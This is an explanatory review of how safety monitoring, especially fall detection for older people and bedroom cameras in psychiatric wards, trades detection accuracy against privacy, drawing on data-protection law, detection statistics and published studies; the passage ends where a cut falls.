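# Monitoring people for safety and protecting their privacy

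## What safety monitoring has to learn about people, and what privacy protects

Safety monitoring is the observation of people to prevent harm, or to bring help quickly after harm has happened. For example, a sensor that can detect an older person's fall in the bedroom at night may also pick up how the person sleeps, undresses and receives visitors. *TaFall* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most falls among older adults happen in private indoor spaces. Monitoring is therefore most promising in the places where people least expect to be observed. *Eyes on privacy*, a 2023 study of home cameras, reports that older people tend to feel that the bedroom is the safest room in the home, although many accidents may happen there, in the dark or when someone is tired.

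How much monitoring does safety require, and do designs that reveal less about people detect danger less well? These questions apply to the driver facing a cabin camera, the worker beside a robot and the AI model user whose conversations a company screens. All of them are *monitored persons*, people whose bodies, behaviour or words a safety system observes. The term includes people the system is not meant to protect, such as a visitor who walks through a monitored bedroom.

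### Four jobs that need different data

Monitoring has at least four purposes, the most obvious of which is raising an alarm in time. This requires current data detailed enough to distinguish the hazard from whatever resembles it, and a location to send help to. A face or a name seldom adds anything, because the operator already knows which room the sensor is in. The data is usually no longer needed once the moment has passed, though a few alarms depend on history, such as one that responds to a person's walk slowing over several weeks.

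Proving that the system works is more demanding. *Safety assurance* is evidence good enough to justify relying on a system to keep harm below a stated level, and it requires many real events, each with a trustworthy record of what happened. Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of falls. A detector that misses exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of catching 299 falls in a row, so the manufacturer needs roughly 300 falls without a miss to make the claim with the usual 95% confidence. Li and colleagues tested their detector on more than 3,000 falls from 35 participants. The trustworthy record often comes from something more revealing than the sensor under test, such as video or an observer in the room. But it can come from consenting volunteers rather than the people the system later protects, provided that the volunteers' falls and rooms resemble theirs.

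To learn from an incident, investigators need context, such as whether the floor was wet, whether a doctor had changed the medication, or whether someone had silenced an earlier alarm. Nobody knows beforehand which detail will matter, so investigators prefer detailed recordings, and they need them kept until somebody reports the incident. They have much less use for recordings of uneventful nights.

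Assigning responsibility requires knowing who was on duty, who acknowledged the alarm and when, and whether anyone altered the record afterwards. This data may also count against the people being monitored, which gives them a reason to resist a system they would have welcomed if it only raised alarms.

An operator who uses one stream of data for all four jobs will end up collecting data in the finest detail, storing it for the longest time and attaching names to it, even though the alarm doesn't require most of this.

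### Five things a design can limit

A *privacy-preserving design* can limit what the sensor captures, in what detail, who sees the result, how long the operator keeps it (its *retention*) and what else anyone uses it for. In the bedroom, a designer might leave out the microphone, replace the picture with a coarse map of body heat, send alerts to one nurse, delete everything after an hour and forbid the care home to use the data to discipline night staff. *Falls Detection and Prevention Systems in Home Care for Older Adults*, a 2021 article, discusses blurred images for bedrooms and bathrooms and video that starts only after a fall. It also raises the question of whether residents should set the threshold that starts recording.

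Restrictions on capture and detail change the detector's input, so they can make it miss a fall. Restrictions on access, retention and reuse mostly take effect after the detector has its input, so they have little effect on the alarm unless a person checks each alert or the detector relies on past data. Their main drawback is that they make it harder to investigate a fall and determine who was responsible.

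### What privacy protects

Which limit matters most depends on what privacy is for, and people disagree about that. *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy* (Westin, 2003) restates a 1967 definition of privacy as a person's claim to determine what others know about him or her, including when they obtain the information and how they use it. Someone who holds this view will care a good deal about being able to switch the monitoring off.

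Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that protecting privacy means collecting and sharing information only in ways that fit the norms of the setting. Telling the night nurse about a fall fits the norms of care, but putting the same information in an insurer's files probably does not.

Other writers start from the experience of being watched. Cohen (2000), in *Examined Lives*, argues that people need some freedom from monitoring, scrutiny and categorisation to develop and exercise autonomy. Richards (2013), in *The Dangers of Surveillance*, adds that surveillance discourages people from trying out unpopular ideas and gives the watcher power over the person watched, including the power to blackmail or discriminate. Richards is mainly concerned with governments, and the worry about ideas applies more readily to monitoring conversations than to detecting falls in a bedroom.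 But the article also quotes the sociologist David Lyon, whose definition of surveillance includes attention to personal details for the purpose of "protection", so a fall sensor still counts as surveillance even if it is installed out of kindness.

The same device can be acceptable under one account of privacy and objectionable under another. Suppose a sensor analyses its signal on its own chip, deletes it at once and sends out only an alert after a fall. The sensor's flow of information suits the setting, and a resident who chose the sensor freely kept control. Someone persuaded by Cohen might still object that a machine sorts every movement in the room into normal and abnormal.

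Some philosophers are sceptical of privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* describes Judith Jarvis Thomson's argument that every privacy claim reduces to rights over property or one's own person, and Catharine MacKinnon's that privacy can shield abuse. MacKinnon's argument applies to care too, because the closed door that protects a resident's dignity also protects a carer who mistreats the resident.

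### Necessity, proportionality and data minimisation

European law turns the five limits roughly into duties. Article 5 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, sets principles for organisations that handle information about identifiable people. Under *purpose limitation*, they must collect data for specified and explicit purposes and not process it further in ways incompatible with those purposes. *Storage limitation* forbids them to keep it in identifiable form for longer than the purposes require. *Data minimisation* requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". Unlike the other requirements, "adequate" means that the data must be sufficient for the purpose. For example, a sensor too coarse to tell a fall from sleep collects personal data without protecting anyone.

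Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires systems to be designed to minimise data. By default, they may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. This limit covers how much data is collected, how extensively it is processed, how long it is stored and how accessible it is. Necessity is judged separately for each purpose, so video is not necessary for an alarm just because an investigator may want it one day.

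The European Union explains its reasoning in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Recital 39 allows personal data to be processed only where the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means". Under recital 4, data protection is not an absolute right and must be balanced against other fundamental rights, according to the principle of proportionality. Recital 46 allows processing that is necessary to protect someone's life. Safety is therefore a good reason to monitor people, but only as far as necessary.

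The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, has a short eight-step guide to assessing necessity and proportionality. To pass the necessity test, a measure must be effective and the least intrusive option. The proportionality test weighs the importance of the aim against the number of people affected, the type of data, how long it is stored and whether it permits precise conclusions about people's private lives. A measure can pass one test and fail the other. For example, filming every room of a care home for a year might be the only way to understand a rare kind of accident, but the intrusion on residents might still outweigh the value of the knowledge.

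A system that removes faces can still fall under these rules. Under recital 26, data is personal if someone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A heat map from the home of a woman who lives alone is about her even if it doesn't show her face. Recital 18 exempts a daughter who installs a sensor at her mother's home for purely family reasons from the regulation, but not the company that supplies the means of processing.

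Some of the text of the EU's data protection rules may change. The Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (21 October 2026) announced the member states' agreed position on simplifying the rules. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that the Council is entering negotiations wanting to keep the existing definition of personal data.

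### Measuring detection

Whether a less intrusive option is "genuinely effective" is a question for measurement. Three quantities do most of the work:

- detection rate = real events that raise an alarm ÷ all real events
- false alarm rate = harmless moments that raise an alarm ÷ all harmless moments
- positive predictive value = real events that raise an alarm ÷ all alarms

Papers often call the detection rate *sensitivity* or *recall*, and the positive predictive value *precision*. *Privacy-aware IoT Fall Detection Services For Aging in Place* (Lakhdari, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a precision of 89.33% for a radar detector, so about 11 of every 100 alarms in the test were false.

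That figure would not carry over to a home, because the positive predictive value depends on how common the event is. Write *D* for the detection rate, *F* for the false alarm rate and *p* for the share of moments that are real events. Then

positive predictive value = *pD* ÷ (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Li and colleagues report a detection rate of 98.26% and a false alarm rate of 0.65% on their test data. At those rates, 99% of alarms would be real if half of all moments were falls, but only 13% would be real if one in every 1,000 moments were a fall.

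How often the system makes a judgement also matters. In 27-day trials in four homes, the same system had a false alarm rate of 0.00126%. That rate would mean about one false alarm a day if the system made a judgement every second, but about one every 55 days if it made one every minute.

### When a filter costs nothing

Blurring, cropping and coarse sensing all act as filters that turn a raw signal *X* into a poorer signal *Y*. Let *H* equal 1 when the hazard is present and 0 when it is absent. Suppose the filter has access only to *X*, so any noise it adds is unrelated to *H*.

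Anyone who holds *X* can run the filter and pass the result to any detector that works on *Y*, getting the same alarms with the same error rates. So no detector using *Y* can beat the best detector using *X*.

It can sometimes equal it. Nothing is lost when *Y* keeps everything in *X* that bears on the hazard, which is to say when

P(*H* = 1 | *X*) = P(*H* = 1 | *Y*)

for every value that *X* can take. Statisticians then call *Y* a *sufficient statistic* for *H*. To see why this is enough, consider how the best detector works. For any ceiling on false alarms, it ranks signals by how much more probable each one is when the hazard is present than when it is absent, and it raises an alarm above some cut-off. A filter that merges only signals with equal ratios leaves this ranking intact. A filter that merges signals with unequal ratios forces the detector to treat alike some cases that it could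 have told apart.

Removing faces from a bedroom camera's picture doesn't make it harder to see that someone is on the floor. But if the picture is reduced to a label that records only whether the person is standing, sitting or lying, the system can't distinguish lying in bed from lying on the floor. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 lying observations are on the floor. An alarm on every one of them catches all 10, with 990 false alarms and a positive predictive value of 1%. An alarm on a random half catches five on average, and the positive predictive value is still 1%. No rule based only on the label can pick out the floor cases more accurately, because all 1,000 observations have the same label.

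Keeping a little more information can recover some of the lost accuracy. Suppose the filter also keeps the time of day, and 9 of the 10 floor observations but only 99 of the 990 bed observations fall in the daytime. An alarm that sounds only when someone is lying down in the daytime then catches 9 of the 10 floor observations, and the positive predictive value rises to about 8%. If the filter instead keeps the height of the body above the floor, and the bed is raised, the detector can separate all 10 floor observations from the rest. This height reveals much less about a person than a face does. Which information the filter keeps matters far more than how much it keeps.

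The argument ultimately implies that the alarm needs only the probability that the hazard is present, given *X*, and that nothing else has to leave the sensor. But some device must compute that probability from the raw signal, so the signal exists somewhere for at least a moment, and it matters who can access it.

Whether the data is sufficient depends on the hazard and the task. If the sensor must also detect strokes, removing faces hides the drooping that can indicate one. A filter that doesn't affect the alarm's performance may still leave an investigator unable to tell which of two carers entered the room.

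### Ideal detectors and real people

The result compares a signal with a filtered copy of itself, so it does not rank different sensors. According to *Toward Dignity-Aware AI* (2025), cameras may do worse in poor light or when furniture blocks the view, while radio signals pass through obstacles but react strongly to changes in the surroundings. In a dark bedroom, a radio sensor may therefore work better than a camera while also revealing less.

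It also assumes an ideal detector, one that makes perfect use of whatever it receives. Real detectors are trained on a limited number of examples, so discarding irrelevant detail can help them by leaving fewer accidental patterns to learn. It can also make them less accurate, for instance when software trained on sharp pictures receives blurred ones, so engineers have to test which effect is larger.

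The weakest assumption is probably that people behave the same whatever sensor is used, because people refuse sensors, cover them, or stay out of their view. In numerous studies in the 2024 review *Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults’ Acceptance*, older adults tolerated motion sensors or microphones at home but rejected cameras. Focus group participants in *Attitudes and perspectives of older adults on technologies for assessing frailty* (2021) accepted every device they were shown except the standard camera, which they rejected mainly because of privacy. But in *Elderly Perception on the Internet of Things-Based Integrated Smart-Home System* (2021), most participants gave privacy much less weight than other considerations. One explained that neighbours share such information to help one another, since family tends to live far away.

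A less accurate fall detector can catch more falls than a better one if more people accept it. *Acceptance and Privacy Perceptions Toward Video-based Active and Assisted Living Technologies*, a 2023 review, describes a Canadian study in which 25 older people with a history of falls watched a six-minute film about video fall detection. Afterwards, 96% were at least partly favourable, but only 48% said they would use it. Most of the others would wait until they lived alone or their health got worse. The group is small, and an answer after a film is a weak guide to what someone will do at home. But if 48% of households did accept the camera, and falls were equally common in homes that accepted and refused it, a camera that caught 99% of falls in the homes that accepted it would catch about 48% of all falls. A coarser sensor that caught only 90% would catch more falls overall if at least 53%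 of households accepted it.

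## Fall detection for older people at home and in care

A discreet sensor that more households accept is an improvement only if it still detects falls in an ordinary bedroom. Engineers have tested hundreds of fall detectors, but mostly on volunteers who fell on purpose. When researchers in Japan tested a privacy-preserving camera on real falls, it missed almost half of them, though staff reports missed far more.

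### What each sensor records and hides

An ordinary colour camera records almost everything a person in the room could see, including faces, bare skin, visitors and the letters on the table. That makes it the best source for finding out later why a fall happened.

A depth camera measures how far away each surface is. Distances alone show the shape of a body and its height above the floor, but no colour and little of the face. However, a device called a depth camera can record more than distances. Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, used a ceiling camera that sends out near-infrared light and produces greyscale pictures of 640 by 480 pixels as well as distances. Software inside the camera reduces the person to a skeleton of 18 points. The resident's privacy depends on whether anyone can access the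 greyscale pictures.

Thermal cameras record heat, so they work at night and don't capture print, colour or most facial detail. Researchers disagree about how much this hides. Analia, Forster and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Approach for Early Detection of Long-Lie Incidents*, chose thermal imaging because it captures heat rather than identifiable pictures. But Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*, write that people and their activities are recognisable in thermal images without further processing. Resolution probably explains some of the disagreement. Analia and colleagues' camera takes 256 by 192 readings, enough for software to find the shoulders and hips in nearly every frame of their test recordings. A sensor with 64 readings would show little more than where a warm body is.

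Radar sends out radio waves and measures the reflections. *Non-Contact Fall Detection System Using 4D Imaging Radar for Elderly Safety* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaging radar that represents a person as a cloud of a few hundred to about 1,500 moving points, without a face or clothes. The radar worked best at two to three metres. At one metre the lower body often disappeared from the data, and beyond six metres the quality dropped sharply. The paper reports 95% accuracy in detecting falls in a test room without obstacles. Radio waves can pass through walls, so a radar may pick up someone in the next room who never agreed to be monitored.

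Pressure sensors under a mattress register whether someone is lying down, sitting up or moving. They record nothing from the rest of the room, but Lahr and colleagues point out that software can estimate sleep stages from the same signal. The sensors cannot detect a fall in the bathroom, so they serve mainly to warn staff that someone is getting up. Floor sensors cover more of the room and pick up footsteps and impacts.

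An accelerometer worn on the body, usually at the waist or wrist, records sudden changes in the wearer's speed, often alongside a gyroscope that records rotation. It records nothing about the room or visitors, and it goes wherever the wearer goes. But it works only while it is charged and worn. Lahr and colleagues note that this gives the wearer some control. Someone who wants an hour of privacy can take the device off, whereas a person monitored by a ceiling sensor can only stay out of its range or refuse it altogether.

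These sensors can't be ranked on a single scale of privacy because they reveal different things. A mattress sensor doesn't record a woman's face, but it does record how she sleeps, which a colour camera in a dark room would largely miss.

### Comparing sensors across 80 studies

In *Fall Detection in Elderly People*, Gorce and Jacquier-Bret (2025) collected 80 studies of detectors for older people's homes and averaged the results by sensor type. In the table, accuracy is the share of all judgements that were right. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the positive predictive value, so it is high only when both are high.

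| Average result | Worn on the body (43 studies) | Placed in the room (30 studies) | Both together (7 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.1% | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| Detection rate | 87.5% | 89.2% | 97.6% |
| False alarm rate | 9.8% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| Positive predictive value | 83.3% | 91.8% | 90.0% |
| F1-score | 85.9% | 90.3% | 98.2% |

Wearables came last on every measure. However, the averages cannot show whether discreet sensors miss more falls, because the middle column combines colour and depth cameras with radar, thermal, sound and vibration sensors. More than half of the studies in that column used cameras, and only a sixth used radar. These sensors can perform very differently. Gorce and Jacquier-Bret describe one test in which depth cameras detected every fall and another in which seismic sensors on an apartment floor detected 86%.

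The type of sensor also explains little of the variation in accuracy, about 1.5% by the review's own measure of effect size. The test data seem to matter more. The average positive predictive value was 68.5% on one public collection of movement recordings and 96% on another, a much wider gap than the one between wearables and room sensors.

In the table, the average F1-score for combined systems is higher than both their average detection rate and their average positive predictive value. No single system could produce this result, because the F1-score is the harmonic mean of the other two measures and cannot exceed the larger of them. The averages within a column must therefore come from different sets of studies.

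Twenty-five of the 80 studies reported at least one perfect score, but a perfect score proves little if the test was small. For example, the review describes a system by Kwolek and colleagues in which an accelerometer detects a possible fall and a depth camera then confirms it. This design could help protect privacy, since the camera could in principle stay off until the accelerometer detects something. The system caught every fall, with an accuracy of 98.33% and a positive predictive value of 96.77%. A test with only 30 falls and 30 harmless activities would give exactly these percentages if it produced one false alarm. Catching all 30 falls would show only, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than about one fall in ten.

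Many of the studies also trained and tested their software on parts of the same collection, recorded under similar conditions. The falls in these collections were simulated.

The wider literature has the same weakness. *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults* (Chen and Yao, 2026) reviewed 243 studies, more than half of which relied mainly on simulated falls in a laboratory. Only 21 were in the review's subgroup of studies validated at least partly in real-world conditions with people aged 65 or over. Even that number seems too high, because the review's table lists four of the 21 as laboratory simulations and one as a test on an existing dataset.

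A volunteer who stages a fall knows it is coming. Khanna, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain in *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia* that dementia disturbs coordination and slows protective reflexes, so a real fall unfolds differently from a staged one. Yet six of the 13 studies in their review tested only healthy people, and several of these reported accuracies of 95% to 100%.

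### Real falls in a Japanese care home

Kamo and colleagues tested their camera with seven residents of a care home for people with Parkinson's disease and related disorders, each for 22 to 63 days. Four had Parkinson's disease and two had progressive supranuclear palsy, a related disease in which falls are a defining symptom. The seventh, who had another related disorder, did not fall during the study. The camera hung from the ceiling of a room about five metres long, and a motor turned it to follow the resident. The system sent an alert when the skeleton's movements met the manufacturer's criteria for a fall, which are a trade secret.

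In the first four residents' recordings, the software sometimes failed to pick the person out of the infrared picture and sometimes put the points of the skeleton in the wrong places. The team updated the software, then tested it on the remaining residents without changing it further.

| | Before the update | After the update | Whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days observed | 122 | 145 | 267 |
| Falls confirmed on video | 40 | 34 | 74 |
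| Falls that raised an alarm | 16 (40.0%) | 23 (67.6%) | 39 (52.7%) |
| Falls that staff reported | 11 (27.5%) | 10 (29.4%) | 21 (28.4%) |
| False alarms | about 15 | about 32 | about 47 |
| Days observed per false alarm | 8.1 | 4.5 | 5.7 |

The numbers of false alarms can be calculated from the positive predictive values that Kamo and colleagues report, 45.3% for the whole study and 41.8% after the update. If 39 real alarms made up 45.3% of the total, there were about 86 alarms, of which 47 were false.

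The system caught nearly twice as many falls as the staff reported. The update seems to have raised the detection rate but also led to more false alarms, though different residents took part before and after it, which may explain the change. The figures are also uncertain. With 34 falls, the 95% confidence interval for the later detection rate runs from 49.5% to 82.6%. The true range is probably wider, because this calculation treats the falls as independent and the same few people fell repeatedly.

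The rate of one false alarm every 5.7 days is for a single room, so a home with 50 such rooms would have about nine a day. The residents in the study fell unusually often, about once every three and a half days. If the same system monitored someone who falls once a year, with the same error rates, it would raise about 64 false alarms in that year and have roughly an even chance of detecting the fall, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

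The detector did not need to store pictures, because the analysis ran inside the camera. For the study, however, the team had to record the rooms day and night. Two researchers identified the 74 falls by watching all 6,272 usable hours of recordings, without knowing which falls had raised an alarm or appeared in the staff's reports. The team left out a 75th fall that they knew had happened outside the camera's view.

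Without the video, the home would have had only alarms and staff reports, and nobody could have counted the falls missing from both. But because the video was recorded, the residents lost much of the privacy that processing inside the camera can offer. Four of the falls happened while a resident was dressing. The residents had given written consent, but the published methods include no date for deleting the recordings.

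Similar care homes could rely on these results without filming their own residents, but every software update changes the detector. Finding out what the new version misses requires either keeping old recordings to test it on or filming people again.

There is less evidence from real falls for radar. Khanna and colleagues summarise a three-month pilot by Can and colleagues (2024) in a Turkish nursing home, where 13 residents had a radar sensor and 13 others did not. The residents with radar had only one fall, which the radar detected. Lahr and colleagues, citing the same pilot, report false alarms above 50%.

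### Filters and what older people accept

If two studies test different sensors on different falls, their results may differ because of the falls. Privacy filters are easier to compare fairly because researchers can apply several to the same recording. *Privacy perception and fall detection accuracy for in-home video assistive monitoring* (2012) describes an early example, in which 376 students watched one-minute videos of household activities, falls and a person lying on the floor after an earlier fall. The researchers had hidden the person's appearance behind a blur, a silhouette, an oval, a box or trailing arrows. With the oval, the students were right about falls 89% of the time, and 88% of them thought it gave enough privacy. They found the blur and the silhouette too revealing.

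Judging how much the oval impairs fall detection requires comparing the 89% with people's results on unfiltered video. Software tests on 23 similar recorded scenes do allow a comparison between filtered and raw video. A detector that followed the height and width of the moving figure caught 91% of falls and gave false alarms in 8% of harmless scenes, both with raw video and with the oval. With a box, it caught only 82% of falls. With a silhouette, it still caught 91% but gave false alarms in 25% of harmless scenes. These differences amount to only one or two scenes. The oval's result is what we would expect from the sufficient-statistic argument, since an oval roughly preserves the height and width that this detector used.

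A newer approach is to let software analyse the full picture and to filter only what people see. The filter then doesn't affect detection, but the person who checks the alarm sees less detail. Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Want to Become a Number*, built a system of this kind and tried it out in Bologna with 13 people aged 65 to 87 and 16 professionals, mostly care workers and psychologists. The software first replaces the person with a picture of the empty room. It then adds a blurred, pixelated or cartoon-like figure, or leaves the room empty. If the software fails to recognise an arm or leg, starting from the empty room keeps that limb from showing at the edge of the filter.

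Most of the older participants preferred the cartoon-like figure, or avatar, because it makes everyone look the same. They distrusted blurring and pixelation, and one woman said she could still recognise herself. Participants were split on removing the person altogether, partly because an empty room gives no sign that the system is working. One of the centre's managers doubted whether anonymity means much for someone who lives alone, since everyone knows who the avatar represents.

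Most of the older adults would accept the system, often on conditions such as being able to switch it off or keep it out of certain rooms. The professionals had expected stronger objections. Some participants felt the cameras would connect them to other people, while others feared carers would stop coming. Maria, aged 87, refused outright: "I would like there to be more doctors, not cameras."

Nearly all of the older participants also liked a feature that removes the filter when the software detects a fall, so that a helper can see how badly the person is hurt. They wanted it even in bedrooms and bathrooms. But with this feature, every false alarm breaches the person's privacy. At the error rates in the Japanese study, the system would have shown the unfiltered picture 86 times in 267 days, and in 47 of those cases nobody had fallen. A designer could reduce the harm by having a helper speak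 to the person first and reveal the picture only if there is no answer.

The sessions in Bologna lasted 45 to 90 minutes, so they captured first impressions rather than the experience of living with a camera. *Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reports that patients and staff in hospitals and care homes were generally satisfied with detection systems, often at rates above 80%. But frequent false alarms, disconnected sensors and battery problems led to *alarm fatigue*, in which staff respond less and less to alerts.

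Sensors monitor carers too. Lahr and colleagues note that sensors could reveal a carer's mistakes and help protect patients from abuse. The same records could clear a carer of a false accusation or show how long they spent in the staff room.

### Whether detection makes people safer

Lee and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of detection systems in hospitals and long-term care. Nine measured how often people fell, and only one, by Holmes and colleagues (2007), found a significant benefit, an average of 1.6 fewer falls a month. None of the four studies that looked at injuries found a significant reduction. In one, by Pham and colleagues, the rate of falls with injury was 0.56 times that of the comparison group (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.79). In another, by Sahota and colleagues, it was 1.60 times as high (0.83 to 3.08). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no difference, so both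 results are compatible with benefit and with harm. Four of the five randomised trials had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The review therefore does not establish whether these systems reduce falls.

Fall counts can mislead because a better detector finds more falls. If the Japanese home had replaced staff reports with alarms as its only record of falls, its count would have risen by 86%, from 21 to 39, without anyone falling more often. Lee and colleagues suspect that this explains why some trials recorded more falls among people with sensors. A fair trial would need to count falls in both groups by the same independent method, such as video, so it would also intrude on the privacy of people without the detector.

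Most of the systems in the review are meant to prevent falls by warning staff when someone leaves a bed or changes posture. Even a perfect warning helps only if a nurse is close enough to arrive in time. Pressure sensors often catch more than 90% of bed exits and posture changes, but with false-positive rates of 30% to 40%.

An alarm that sounds after a fall can shorten the time someone spends on the floor but cannot prevent the fall, so the number of falls is the wrong measure of its value. Analia and colleagues list dehydration, pressure ulcers, infections and sometimes death among the consequences of a *long lie*, in which someone stays on the floor for a long time after a fall. They cite a finding that nearly 98% of long lies happen to people who are alone at home, and controlled trials in which systems with colour cameras shortened the time on the ground. In the Turkish pilot, staff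 went promptly to the resident whose fall the radar had detected, but discovered the two falls in the other group only afterwards. Three falls are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how an alarm can bring help sooner without reducing the number of falls.

A fall detection system might not need to report every fall. Kamo and colleagues suspect that staff missed some falls because the resident had got up again before anyone came. Analia and colleagues built a thermal system that detects a fall and then checks whether the person stays still, for 15 minutes in their demonstration. Waiting keeps brief stumbles private and should reduce false alarms, but it delays help for someone with a broken hip. So far the evidence comes from ten healthy adults with an average age of 29, who acted out the falls.

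Video can also help to prevent the next fall, because written reports of falls are unreliable. Khanna and colleagues describe a study by Yang and colleagues (2015) that compared incident reports from long-term care with video of the same falls. The reports matched the video on the cause of the imbalance in only 45.5% of cases, and on what the person had been doing in 45.1%. In the Japanese home, video showed that 73% of falls were backwards and that 30% happened while the resident was reaching for something, details that a detector that only sends alerts would not have provided. Kamo and colleagues suggest wheelchairs that lock automatically and footrests that stay raised by default.

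The most encouraging result for preventing falls also comes from a camera. According to Khanna and colleagues, Wright and Singh (2022) found 48% fewer falls at night after a hospital introduced camera-based monitoring for patients with dementia. Staff spent 71% fewer hours on one-to-one observation, so some patients may have had more privacy from people while a camera watched them. The study was retrospective, not randomised, so other changes on the ward could explain part of the difference. Depth cameras, which record less detail, might achieve something similar. In *Automated Depth Video Monitoring For Fall Reduction*, Brown Kramer, Sabalka and colleagues (2020) describe a depth-camera system that alerts hospital staff to unsafe behaviour before a fall. They state that it reduces falls, but most of them work for the company that makes it.

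### Consent in dementia

Lahr and colleagues hold that staff must switch off a sensor if a patient who is able to decide refuses it. People with advanced dementia usually cannot make this decision, so staff, relatives or guardians have to decide for them, guided by what the person wrote down earlier or would presumably want. In Switzerland, relatives have a legal right to decide for someone who has lost capacity, but their decision may also be influenced by reasons of their own, such as curiosity about what the person does all day.

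Lahr and colleagues argue that unobtrusive sensors should become a clinical standard in dementia care, especially for patients at increased risk of falling, even where valid consent is impossible. Such a patient cannot recognise the danger, and a nurse alerted when the patient tries to get out of bed can come and help. Lahr and colleagues think staff can assume this is in the patient's interest, on condition that they choose the least intrusive system that works, regularly review whether the patient still needs it, and tell relatives and visitors about it. In a psychiatric hospital, staff should also mention it in the treatment plan. There should be no sign on the outside of the door, because it could stigmatise the patient.

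The case for monitoring people who cannot refuse is weakest where it assumes a benefit. Lahr and colleagues cite preliminary results in which sensors halved the number of falls, but the trials that Lee and colleagues reviewed do not confirm such an effect. Weak evidence is a bigger problem for these people than for other patients, because they cannot act on doubts about the system. The case is stronger for an alarm that brings help to a person on the floor, since almost anyone would want that.

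Whether a sensor gives a patient more or less freedom also depends on what the nurse does after an alarm, so its effect can differ between wards. The sensor itself restricts nobody's movement, but a nurse can use the alert either to walk the patient to the toilet or to send them back to bed. Lahr and colleagues want staff to support what the patient was trying to do.

Khanna and colleagues recommend continuing *assent*, which means revisiting the decision with the person, the family and any legal representative for as long as the monitoring lasts. They argue that one signature at the start is not enough because the person's understanding changes as the disease progresses. On this view, a resident who keeps covering the sensor has probably withdrawn her agreement, even if she cannot explain why.

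Research faces the same difficulty with consent. Kamo and colleagues excluded anyone who had severe dementia or could not give informed consent, so their detection rates come only from residents who could agree to the cameras. Many of the people who most need an alarm cannot give that consent. Lahr and colleagues consider it important to include such patients in clinical research because doctors otherwise lack evidence about how to treat them. Including them in studies of fall detectors would mean presuming that they would agree to both the sensor and the video used to check what it misses.

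## Camera monitoring in psychiatric hospital bedrooms

Many psychiatric patients understand what a bedroom camera does but have no right to leave the hospital that installed it. English mental health wards have used one system, Oxevision, since at least 2017. According to Hits Radio's *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*, half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run these hospitals, have used it. Some patients prefer the camera to staff shining a torch through the door at night. But nobody has shown convincingly that the system makes patients safer, and being watched can make some of them more ill.

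### What the camera records and who sees it

Oxevision, made by LIO (formerly Oxehealth), is a white box mounted high on the bedroom wall. It contains an infrared-sensitive camera, so it works in the dark. Software can measure a pulse from the video because each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin, which slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. It can also detect breathing from the movement of the chest.

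Staff use the system from a screen in the nurses' station or from a tablet. *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of view, each lasting up to 15 seconds. Staff measuring pulse and breathing can see clear video, but staff responding to an alert see only blurred video. The Bologna system, by contrast, removed its filter in an emergency. Rules differ between hospitals. At Broadmoor, a high-secure hospital, staff can see unblurred video only in exceptional circumstances and with express permission, according to *A service evaluation of passive remote monitoring technology for patients* (Dewa, Broyd and colleagues, 2023).

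Alerts depend mainly on where the patient is. The National Survivor User Network (NSUN), a user-led mental health network, says in its *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* that alerts are triggered when the patient is out of view, the patient is in the bathroom, or someone else enters the room. Dewa and colleagues add getting out of bed and spending unusually long in the bathroom. People do most of these things every day, so an alert is often only a reason to check on the patient.

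Williamson (2026) reports in *‘Creepy’ Bedroom Surveillance Tech a ‘Clear Legal Risk’ for NHS Trusts* that staff can watch for only 15 seconds at a time, but the camera films around the clock. At Broadmoor, the system keeps encrypted video for up to 24 hours and then overwrites it. Some hospitals also use recordings to investigate incidents. With a 24-hour limit, staff would have to request the video within a day, so it would be gone if an incident came to light later.

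### Looking in through the door

In the older practice, staff look in through a window in the bedroom door. At Broadmoor they do this every 15 to 30 minutes, so if something goes wrong at a random moment, the next check comes on average 7.5 to 15 minutes later. Griffiths and colleagues summarise a cost model by Malcolm and colleagues (2022) that assumes each patient in a psychiatric intensive care unit is checked 28.8 times a night for 23 seconds each time, which adds up to only about 11 minutes of observation.

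Broadmoor patients said staff made noise and shone lights through the window to check that they were still breathing. Dewa and colleagues cite research linking poor sleep to aggression and suicidal behaviour, so frequent checks may increase the danger they are meant to reduce. Going into the room to take a pulse can also be unsafe for staff.

A camera could therefore be less intrusive than the routine checks it supplements. Hospital policies generally describe it as an addition to those checks, but the financial case for it depends on staff observing less. In a cost model by Buckley and colleagues (2024), also in the review, an average acute ward saves about £123,000 a year before paying for the system. About 84% of this comes from less one-to-one observation, in which a staff member stays with one patient, and only about 10% from fewer self-harm incidents. Griffiths and colleagues find it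 unclear how Oxevision can supplement usual care and also reduce its cost.

### What the 2024 review found

Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of surveillance technology in mental health wards, including ordinary security cameras, cameras worn by staff and location trackers. They rated 16 studies as low quality, five as medium and 11 as high. Nine studies dealt with Oxevision. They rated eight of these as low quality, and all eight had conflicts of interest, such as funding from the manufacturer or authors who worked for it. The ninth was the Broadmoor study.

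The main results for Oxevision come from before-and-after comparisons at a single trust in Coventry and Warwickshire:

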